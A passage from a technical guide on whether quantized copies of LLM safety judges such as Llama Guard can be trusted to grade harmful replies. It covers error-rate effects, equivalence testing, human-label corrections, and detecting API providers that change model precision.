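Under a 6% limit, the second copy would fail a subject model that the original judge would pass. The first copy makes the subject model look slightly safer while missing a quarter more of the harm.

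The reported rate is much more sensitive to false positives than to recall because there are 19 harmless replies for every harmful one. A one-point change in the false positive rate moves the reported rate by 0.95 points, while a one-point change in recall moves it by only 0.05. An evaluator who compares only the reported rates of two judges will therefore learn much more about changes in false alarms than about missed harm.

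Errors can also cancel out in the reported rate. If recall falls to 0.75 and the false positive rate rises from 2% to about 2.26%, the reported rate stays at 5.9%, but the judge misses 12.5 harmful replies instead of 10.

If 5% of responses were harmful and the error rates in Meta's model card applied, quantizing Llama Guard 3 to 8 bits would lower the harmful rate it reports for the same English responses by 0.03 percentage points. The reported rate would fall from 7.2% to 6.9% for multilingual responses and from 21.1% to 19.1% for tool use.

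### First-pass triage

Quantization is easiest to defend in triage, where a quantized judge reads every reply and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger judge or a person. The second reader removes false alarms, so a higher false positive rate costs money but does little damage to the result. Quantization also saves the most here, because the first judge reads every reply.

Many of the errors that rounding causes can be corrected. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that sending inputs whose top two scores were close to the full-precision model recovered most of the accuracy that classifiers had lost. Only a small share of inputs had to be sent.

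If the first judge confidently passes a harmful reply, the second reader never checks it. For this reason, *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a comparison of 14 safety judges, treats recall as the critical measure for safety uses. An evaluator can let fewer harmful replies through by setting a low threshold for flagging. In the worked example, suppose a lower threshold raises the copy's recall to 0.95 and its false positive rate to 10%. The second reader then checks about 143 of the 1,000 replies, and 2.5 harmful ones get through. Checking a random sample of the unflagged replies would show whether more harmful ones are getting through than expected.

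Triage is less reliable if people review only the highest-scoring replies, such as the top 100. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization* found that 4-bit models can keep their classification accuracy but still rank items very differently in search tasks, including which item comes first. A fixed threshold avoids much of this problem because only replies that score near it can cross it.

### Tracking one model over time

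An evaluator who tests each new version of a model mainly needs to know whether its harm rate is rising or falling. A constant bias matters little for this, as with the judge that scored every answer 23 points too high. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, derive a formula that applies to harm rates. In the notation of the worked example, if the true harm rate goes from h₁ to h₂ and the judge doesn't change, then

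change in reported rate = (recall − false positive rate) × (h₂ − h₁).

With a judge that has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 2%, the measured rate changes by 78% as much as the true rate. A fall in the true rate from 5% to 4% appears as a fall from 5.90% to 5.12%. Constant error rates can shrink a change, but they can't reverse it if the judge is better than chance.

If the judge does change between the two tests, the formula gains two terms:

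(change in recall) × h₂ + (change in false positive rate) × (1 − h₂).

A change in the judge's error rates can create a trend or reverse a real one. Suppose the evaluator switches to a quantized copy of the judge with a 3% false positive rate just as the model's true harm rate falls from 5% to 4%. The reported rate rises from 5.90% to 6.08%, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model had become more dangerous.

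A quantized judge is acceptable for tracking safety scores over time if the evaluator uses the same copy from the start. An evaluator who switches copies partway through can regrade the stored replies from earlier tests with the new copy, so that all the scores come from the same judge.

Keeping the judge's weights fixed may not be enough to keep its scores consistent. Abbas and colleagues found that with LLM.int8(), the 8-bit method in a widely used Hugging Face library, a model's answers depended on which items it processed in the same batch. In six models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, rearranging the batches changed between 57% and 119% as many answers as quantization did. The 4-bit NF4 copies didn't have this problem. This evidence is indirect because the models were answering questions rather than grading safety, but Meta's 8-bit Llama Guard 3 probably uses the same method.

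The judge's error rates can also change when the subject model's writing style changes. Abbas and colleagues describe a keyword detector that failed to recognize refusals containing a curly apostrophe. A new version of the subject model that used curly apostrophes more often would have seemed to refuse less. Language models classify text less literally than keyword lists do, but style still affects their scores, and keeping the judge fixed doesn't prevent this at any precision.

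### Comparing models

If one quantized judge grades every model, its errors partly cancel when the models are compared. Rankings can stay similar under much larger changes than quantization usually causes. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) scored 79 models with two very different judges, a keyword detector and GPT-4o-mini. The judges produced different harm rates but ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be an identical order.

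Even with a correlation of 0.87 across 79 models, many models ranked next to each other could swap order. The models may also have differed widely in safety, so the correlation is weak evidence about the order of two that are close.

The cancellation also fails if the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on another. Prosvirnin and colleagues found a possible case, in which an automatic grader rated 34.5% of Qwen3-4B-SafeRL's replies to forbidden requests as harmful, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary Qwen3-4B. The safety-trained model tends to say that a request is illegal and then offer a safe alternative, and the researchers suspect that the grader mistook these long answers for harmful instructions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges against 6,442 human-verified samples, similarly warns that an attack that seems to make a model more harmful may only be producing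 text that the judge wrongly flags.

Nobody appears to have measured whether quantization makes such uneven errors worse. Until someone does, a quantized judge is suitable for finding large differences between models, but the unquantized judge or a person should decide close comparisons.

Comparing a score from the original judge with a score from its quantized copy is harder to justify. *MUSE* (2026), which introduces an evaluation platform, shows how much a change of judge can matter. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 labeled the same 190 conversation turns, and GPT-4o counted 12.1% as compliance with a harmful request, while GPT-5.2 counted 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements over what counted as compliance, GPT-4o labeled the turn as compliance and GPT-5.2 did not. Two different models differ far more than a judge and its quantized copy, but the example shows that disagreements between judges don't always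 cancel out.

### Release decisions

A developer may decide in advance to release a model only if its reported harm rate is below a limit. The best argument for using a quantized judge is that it can grade more replies for the same money. At a reported rate of 5.9%, the 95% margin of error from sampling is about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 replies and about 0.5 with 10,000. If the developer can't afford to run the original judge on more than 1,000 replies, the quantized copy may give a more accurate estimate, provided quantization changes the reported rate only slightly.

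Grading more replies doesn't remove that shift, which can decide whether a model near the limit passes. A copy that flags too much can block an acceptable model, as in the worked example, while one that flags too little can let an unacceptable model through. Suppose the true harm rate is 6.5% and the limit is again 6%. The original judge reports 7.1%, and the model fails. A copy with a recall of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 1% reports 5.8%, and the model passes. The 4-bit Llama Guard 4 and 8-bit Llama Guard 3 copies also seem to flag less than the originals, though the shift is smaller.

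The limit may also depend on the judge. If a developer chose 6% after seeing how the original judge scored earlier models, 6% does not necessarily represent the same level of safety under another judge.

A quantized judge is a reasonable choice when the result is far from the limit, for example a reported rate of 1% or 15% against a limit of 6%. When the result is close to the limit, the developer should use the original judge and have people check a sample of its verdicts, because the original isn't reliable enough to be used alone either. Abbas and colleagues compared two safety judges with human labels on 86 replies from small models. The 7-billion-parameter WildGuard caught 81.5% of the replies that fully or partly complied with a harmful request, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 55.6%. The sample was small, but the gap is several times larger than the average losses in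 the Llama Guard cards. A developer with human labels can also correct the reported rate for the judge's known errors.

### Rare and severe harms

Some evaluations look for replies that almost never occur but would be very serious, such as usable instructions for a weapon. Quantized judges may handle these well, because a flagrant violation should have a wide decision margin, so rounding is unlikely to reverse the verdict. The results in *Jagged Robustness* indirectly support this, as does Twagirayezu and Mitra's finding that 8-bit GPTQ didn't measurably reduce refusals of harmful medical requests in any of their five models.

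When severe replies are rare, it is hard to confirm that quantization has made a judge miss more of them, because the overall rate of flagged replies barely changes. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is severe, and an evaluator grades 100,000. A judge with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 2% catches eight of the ten severe replies and raises about 2,000 false alarms, for a reported rate of 2.008%. If quantization halved its recall, the judge would catch four, but the reported rate would fall only to 2.004%.

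Testing the copy on a collection of known severe examples is more informative, but such collections are often small. If the copy catches all 50 severe replies that the original caught, it could still miss about 6% of similar replies. Severe harm may also be hard to recognize when it appears in technical language or is spread over several messages, and the margin may then be narrow.

Average scores on ordinary tests can hide a quantized judge's failures. The 4-bit copy of Llama Guard 4 lost 4.9 points of recall on stereotypes, while its mean recall fell by 0.8. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's engineers saw a more extreme version when they quantized the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 to FP8. Some settings occasionally produced corrupted responses even though benchmark results stayed strong. A judge that fails this way on one reply in several thousand would pass almost any standard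 test.

For these harms, a quantized judge shouldn't be the only one to clear a reply, but it can help search replies that would otherwise go unread. An evaluator who can run the original judge on only 100,000 replies might run a quantized copy with a low threshold on another million, and send whatever it flags to the original judge and then to a person. Any severe reply found this way is a real finding, but finding none would be weak evidence that there are none.

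## How to test a quantized judge before relying on it

An evaluator can test a quantized judge by having it and the original grade the same items, then comparing their verdicts on each item. Much of this design comes from Kaya, who used it to compare chat models with their quantized copies. It also suits judges, because both comparisons produce a pair of labels for each item. No published study of a quantized judge covers every step described here.

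### Keep everything but the weights the same

The evaluator should first write down the equivalence margin, which is the largest net shift they will tolerate, and the groups of items they will report separately. Anyone who picks the margin after seeing the results can pick one that the quantized copy passes. Kaya recorded the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them.

The evaluator then fixes the rest of the setup, since a change to any part of it can alter verdicts:

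- The prompt includes text that the evaluator may never see. Llama's chat template inserts the current date, so Kaya set a fixed one.
- The decoding settings include the output limit as well as the temperature. A copy that writes longer explanations may reach the limit before it gives a verdict.
- The parser, which extracts the verdict, needs a separate category for missing verdicts. One of Kaya's 4-bit copies sometimes failed to stop, and in 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts it invented the user's next message. A judge with this fault might grade an invented answer, and a parser that takes the last verdict would record the wrong one.
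- The serving software should be the same for both judges. If the 4-bit format runs only in llama.cpp, the original should run there too, at 16 bits.

A quick check can identify a broken copy without a full test. Kaya measured how much probability each copy gave to the original model's replies. For a GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B, the typical probability per token fell by a factor of more than 10,000, so Kaya excluded it. This check can miss smaller changes that still matter, so a copy that passes still needs further testing.

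### Choose the test items

The main sample should be a random draw from the answers the judge will grade in practice, covering every subject model. Only this sample can show how much churn and net shift to expect in use. The evaluator then adds groups of items on which quantization is more likely to cause trouble:

- near-ties, which the original's decision margins reveal, or items on which its repeated runs disagree if it explains before giving a verdict
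- answers that people have already labelled harmful, because an ordinary sample contains too few to measure recall
- transcripts as long as any the judge will have to read
- pairs of answers, each shown in both orders
- pairs in which a small edit makes one answer worse

The edited pairs test whether the judge detects what it is supposed to measure. Chen and colleagues found that all seven of their judges detected edits that widened a scientific claim more often than edits that made it sound more certain, by an average of 12 points.

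Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for the evaluator's own items. Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter answer gives the correct verdict on 59.7% of RewardBench pairs, so a quantized judge could keep part of its accuracy there by relying on length. Short benchmarks can also hide the effects of quantization, so Kimi's test suite for companies that host its models, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, includes a mathematics test with long outputs. A judge that writes long explanations needs a similar test.

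### Run the original twice

The test needs at least four runs on the same items: two of the original judge, one of an 8-bit copy and one of the 4-bit copy. Comparing the two runs of the original gives the noise floor, which is how much scores vary without quantization. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites work from Thinking Machines Lab that traces differences between responses to identical requests to the varying batch sizes on a busy server. The second run should therefore use a different item order and a normal server load, or the noise floor may look lower than it will be in use.

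The table shows invented results for 1,000 answers. The original judge labelled 200 of them "unsafe" in its first run, and each row compares another run with that one.

| Run | "Unsafe" to "safe" | "Safe" to "unsafe" | Churn | Net shift (points) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, second run | 4 | 5 | 0.9% | +0.1 | 0.97 |
| 8-bit copy | 7 | 6 | 1.3% | −0.1 | 0.96 |
| 4-bit copy | 18 | 12 | 3.0% | −0.6 | 0.91 |

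The 4-bit copy's churn is 2.1 points above the noise floor. Subtracting the noise floor matters most when the judge samples its words at random. With sampling turned on, two runs of Kaya's original Llama-3.2-3B received different labels on 18.9% of prompts, while the original and its 4-bit copy differed on 19.4%, only 0.5 points more. This evidence is indirect because Kaya quantized the model that wrote the replies rather than the judge.

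Testing an 8-bit copy alongside the 4-bit one helps locate the cause of a problem. If both copies differ sharply from the original, the likely cause is a setup mistake, such as a different prompt template, as probably happened in *The Illusion of Equivalency*. If only the 4-bit copy differs, the cause is more likely its low precision or quantization method, and the evaluator already has results for the 8-bit copy, which is a safer alternative.

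The evaluator should also calculate the results separately for each group of answers. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers are long transcripts, and the 4-bit copy changes 11 of them from "unsafe" to "safe" and one the other way. Its net shift is −10 points on long transcripts and +0.4 points on the other answers, so the overall shift of −0.6 points hides a serious problem with long transcripts.

### Test for a difference and for equivalence

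McNemar's test checks whether the changes favour one direction. It ignores the items on which the judges agree and treats each changed verdict as a coin toss. The exact version calculates how often fair tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For the 4-bit copy's 18 and 12 changes, this probability is 0.36, which is not significant evidence of a shift. For the 11 and 1 changes on long transcripts, it is 0.006. An evaluator who tests five groups should multiply this by five, to 0.03, to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm.

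A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the judges are equivalent. Suppose an evaluator grades only 100 answers, and the quantized copy changes five verdicts, all from "unsafe" to "safe". The unsafe rate falls by 5 points, but the exact test gives a p-value of 0.06. With five or fewer changed verdicts, the test can't reach the usual 5% significance level.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof by asking whether the data rule out a shift larger than the margin. For n items, with churn and shift written as fractions,

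standard error = √((churn − shift²) / n),

90% interval = shift ± 1.645 × standard error.

The judges are equivalent if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the method combines two tests, each at the 5% level. One test rules out a large fall and the other rules out a large rise.

For the 4-bit copy, the standard error is 0.55 points and the interval runs from −1.5 to +0.3. With a margin of 1 point, the evaluator has found neither a significant difference nor equivalence, and needs more items. With a very large test, an evaluator can find both a significant difference and equivalence. If 600 of 20,000 verdicts change, 330 in one direction and 270 in the other, the shift of 0.3 points is significant, but its interval of 0.1 to 0.5 lies well within the margin.

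In Kaya's results, the conclusion depended on the amount of data. Automatic labels on 562 prompts showed that 4-bit and 16-bit Llama-3.2-3B were equivalent within a margin of 5 points when continuing harmful replies, with an interval of −3.0 to +3.0. A smaller set of human labels gave a similar estimate, +0.7, but its interval of −9.1 to +10.7 was far too wide to establish equivalence.

These formulas assume independent items, but the scores for two orders of the same pair, or for several answers to one prompt, tend to change together. The evaluator can allow for this with a bootstrap, which recalculates the shift many times on random resamples of whole prompts.

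### How many items to grade

If the observed shift is exactly zero, the 90% interval fits within the margin when

n ≥ 1.645² × churn / margin².

With 3% churn and a margin of 1 point, this gives about 810 items. That number is too small to plan on, because the interval would then only just fit, and any imbalance in the changes would push it past the margin. To have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true shift is zero, the evaluator needs

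n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × churn / margin²,

or about 2,570 items. The next table applies this formula to other cases.

| Churn | Margin 0.5 points | Margin 1 point | Margin 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10,280 | 2,570 | 640 |
| 6% | 20,550 | 5,140 | 1,280 |
| 12% | 41,110 | 10,280 | 2,570 |

The test needs even more items if the quantized copy truly shifts the unsafe rate, even slightly. For a shift of 0.5 points, with 3% churn and a margin of 1 point, it needs about 7,420. A pilot run on a few hundred items gives a rough estimate of churn for planning. None of these items needs a human label, so the main cost is running the original judge.

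Recall needs its own sample-size calculation because it depends only on harmful answers. Suppose quantization changes 5% of verdicts on harmful answers, and the evaluator wants to rule out a fall in recall of more than 2 points. If recall hasn't really changed, the evaluator needs about 770 harmful answers to have an 80% chance of ruling out such a fall. If 5% of answers are harmful, a random sample would need roughly 15,500 answers to contain that many, so the test set needs a separate group of known harmful answers.

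### Spend human labels on the disagreements

If a verdict can take only two values, exactly one judge is right whenever the two disagree, so labelling only the disagreements is enough to show which judge is more accurate. For example, if the judges disagree on 30 of 1,000 answers, and people side with the original on 19 and with the 4-bit copy on 11, the copy is less accurate by 0.8 percentage points.

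Estimating recall also requires labels on items where the judges agree, because both may have missed the same harm. A random sample of these items is enough if the evaluator weights it correctly. The next table continues the example with 130 human labels.

| Verdicts | Items | Labelled | Found harmful | Items each label represents | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "unsafe" | 182 | 50 | 45 | 3.64 | 163.8 |
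| Only the original "unsafe" | 18 | 18 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Only the copy "unsafe" | 12 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Both "safe" | 788 | 50 | 2 | 15.76 | 31.5 |

The weighted total is about 212 harmful answers. The original caught 175.8 of them (83% recall) and the copy caught 168.8 (80%). Without the weights, the gap would look much larger, at 89% against 78%, because disagreements are overrepresented in the labelled set.

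The last row is the weakest part of this estimate because each harmful answer found there represents almost 16. Finding 2 in 50 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, and this uncertainty alone would put the copy's recall between 58% and 91%. An evaluator who needs an accurate recall figure should use any extra labels on answers that both judges called safe.

Kaya used the same approach on pairs of replies from original and 4-bit chat models, labelling all 250 pairs whose replies had received different automatic labels and 150 of the others. The replies appeared in random order, with no sign of which model wrote them or what label the judge gave. People who check a quantized judge should likewise not see either judge's verdict.

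### Correct the reported rate

If the copy has a consistent bias, an evaluator with human labels can correct the reported rate. The Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests, reverses the effect of the judge's errors:

corrected rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

A correction fitted to the original judge doesn't work for the quantized copy. In the earlier example with a true harm rate of 5%, the original has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, and reports 5.90%. The formula corrects this to (5.90 − 2)/(80 − 2), or 5.0%. The copy with a false positive rate of 3% reports 6.85%. With the copy's own error rates, the formula also gives 5.0%, but with the original's error rates it gives (6.85 − 2)/(80 − 2), or 6.2%.

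The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates harmful answers from harmless ones. A small J magnifies mistakes in the error rates. Here J is 0.78, and a 1-point mistake in the false positive rate moves the result by 1.2 points. If J were 0.30, the same mistake would move it by more than 3 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared this formula with prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. In the version called PPI++,

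estimate = human rate on labelled items + λ × (judge's rate on all items − judge's rate on labelled items).

Suppose people label 200 random answers and find 5.5% harmful. The copy flags 7.5% of the same answers and 6.85% of the full set, so the labelled sample is probably slightly more harmful than average. Setting λ to minimize the expected random error gives a value of about 0.57, so the estimate is 5.5 + 0.57 × (6.85 − 7.5), or 5.1%. If the full set is large, using the judge's verdicts reduces the 95% margin of error from about 3.0 points to 2.3. When a judge is poor, λ approaches zero and the estimate approaches the rate from the human labels alone.

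Fiedler tested the methods by comparing the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, on two MMLU-Pro subjects. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
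| PPI++ | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the standard correction made a wrong estimate much worse, and its interval excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so error rates measured on one model did not apply to the other. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval from −64 to +53. PPI++ gave the right direction but overstated the difference. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each subject model and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

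Fiedler didn't test a quantized judge, but the results support measuring a judge's error rates again after quantizing it. Human labels describe the answers rather than the judge, so they remain valid after the swap. An evaluator can run the quantized copy on the answers that people labelled for the original and calculate new error rates without paying for new labels. For PPI++, these answers must be a random sample of the answers from the subject model under evaluation. The labels from the disagreement exercise need weights before they can be used this way.

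### Correct numerical scores

For scores on a scale, an evaluator can use quantile matching, a method from *Quantiles, Not Points*, to convert the judge's scores to human ratings. The researchers tested it with four judges on five datasets with 5-point scales. The median error fell from about 0.77 points to 0.53, and the share of scores that exactly matched the human score rose by about 31%, to 55%. Between 100 and 200 labelled items were usually enough. Across the correction methods the researchers tested, stopping at 200 items typically gave an error 5 to 6% above each run's lowest.

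Matching can correct a copy that grades too harshly, but it can't undo churn because it never reverses the order of two scores. An answer that the copy wrongly ranks below another won't move above it. The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction. The method also needs a consistent rubric, and no correction method reached the researchers' target on BiGGen Bench, where the rubric changes from item to item.

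The researchers didn't test a quantized copy, which would need its own conversion. The evaluator should check the converted scores on labelled items that weren't used to fit the conversion. Without this check, a judge whose scores had nothing to do with quality could appear corrected, because matching would still give its scores the right overall distribution.

### When a provider changes the precision

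Evaluators who run the judge on their own computers can record a hash of its weight files, a short code that changes if any weight does, but those who use an API can't check the files.

OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many providers. By default, it picks a provider for each request partly at random, favouring those with low prices and good reliability. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that such services acknowledge differences in quantization among their providers, so one batch of verdicts can come from differently quantized copies of the same judge. An evaluator can fix and record the provider, as Chen and colleagues did, and can also accept only certain precisions, according to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*. One of the precision labels is "unknown", so the evaluator should list the acceptable ones explicitly.

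These settings depend on what providers disclose. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) recommends keeping the model name that an API returns, but as evidence rather than proof, because the provider controls that name.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a check that needs only the text of a model's replies. The auditor sends the same 25 prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about 10 replies per prompt from each. The test compares replies to the same prompt token by token. If replies from different sources match less often than replies from the same source, the two models probably differ. In simulations, the median chance of detecting quantization or a watermark was 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and flagged 11 as different from Meta's released weights. Each audit cost less than a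 dollar. The test can't identify the cause of a difference, so some of the 11 may not have been quantized.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) later ran the same test with similar settings in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found it less reliable for 8-bit copies. On smaller models, it detected 8-bit substitution less than 20% of the time. It worked better on larger models, but its power fell to chance when only a fifth of the replies came from the 8-bit copy. Classifiers trained to tell 8-bit copies from originals by their text were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model what it was didn't help either.

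Four-bit copies can be easier to detect, depending on the prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B. With a prompt that allowed many possible answers, about 72 queries were enough to detect the copy even if it answered only a tenth of them. With a more predictable prompt, the copy was too similar to the original to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers use different decoding settings and software, so a difference doesn't prove quantization. A passed test doesn't prove that the provider serves the right model, either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that Model Equality Testing covers only the samples it examines.

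Log probabilities are more sensitive than text to changes in a model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent a single letter to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the log probabilities of the first token of the reply. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Their benchmark included models with small random changes to the weights but no quantized models. The method detects changes over time, so it would miss a copy that the provider had quantized from the start.

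The most relevant check for a judge is to rerun a fixed set of grading items and compare the verdicts. Near-ties make the set more sensitive. Suppose it has 200 of them, and 2% of verdicts change between runs of the same model, but 10% would change if a 4-bit copy replaced it unannounced. A full switch would change about 20 verdicts instead of 4, which the evaluator would notice. If the copy handled only a tenth of requests, the expected number would be 5.6, too close to 4 to stand out. The check therefore works best after the evaluator has restricted requests to one provider.

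A dishonest provider could recognize a test set and send it to the original model, so the evaluator should keep the items private and mix them with ordinary requests. Cai and colleagues see a stronger solution in secure hardware that can prove which model is running. In their test, the hardware reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, but providers must agree to offer it.

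### Accept, recalibrate or reject

The evaluator can now apply the rule they wrote down at the start. The table gives a reasonable version.

| Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Accept | The 90% interval for the net shift lies within the margin, overall and in every group that matters. The data also rule out an unacceptable fall in recall. |
| Recalibrate | The copy separates good answers from bad ones about as well as the original, but its scores shift by a similar amount for every subject model. New thresholds, temperatures or score corrections, fitted to the copy, remove the shift on items left out of the fitting. |
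| Reject | The copy misses more harm than the original even after the evaluator adjusts its threshold to give the same false positive rate, its shift differs between subject models, or it often fails to return a verdict. |

If the interval crosses the margin and no condition for rejection applies, the evaluator should grade more items instead of accepting the quantized copy. A filter or a best-of-n system also needs a limit on churn above the noise floor.

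A quantized judge can be accurate enough for one use but not another. In the running example, the 4-bit copy misses too much harm in long transcripts. The evaluator could keep using the original judge for those and test the copy on another 2,000 or so shorter answers before deciding whether to use it for the rest.

A published evaluation that uses a quantized judge should report:

- the exact model, quantization method, settings and quantization sample, with a file hash, or the provider and dates of use for an API
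- the prompt, decoding settings, parser and software version
- the number and source of the test items, including how the evaluator chose the near-ties
- the churn between two runs of the original, and the churn of each copy
- the number of verdicts that changed in each direction, with the net shift, its 90% interval and the margin chosen in advance
- kappa, along with how common each label was
- the same results for each group of items and each subject model
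- the number of missing verdicts for each judge
- recall and false positive rate against human labels, with intervals, and how the evaluator chose and weighted the labelled items
- the raw scores as well as any corrected ones, with the correction method and the judge used to fit it
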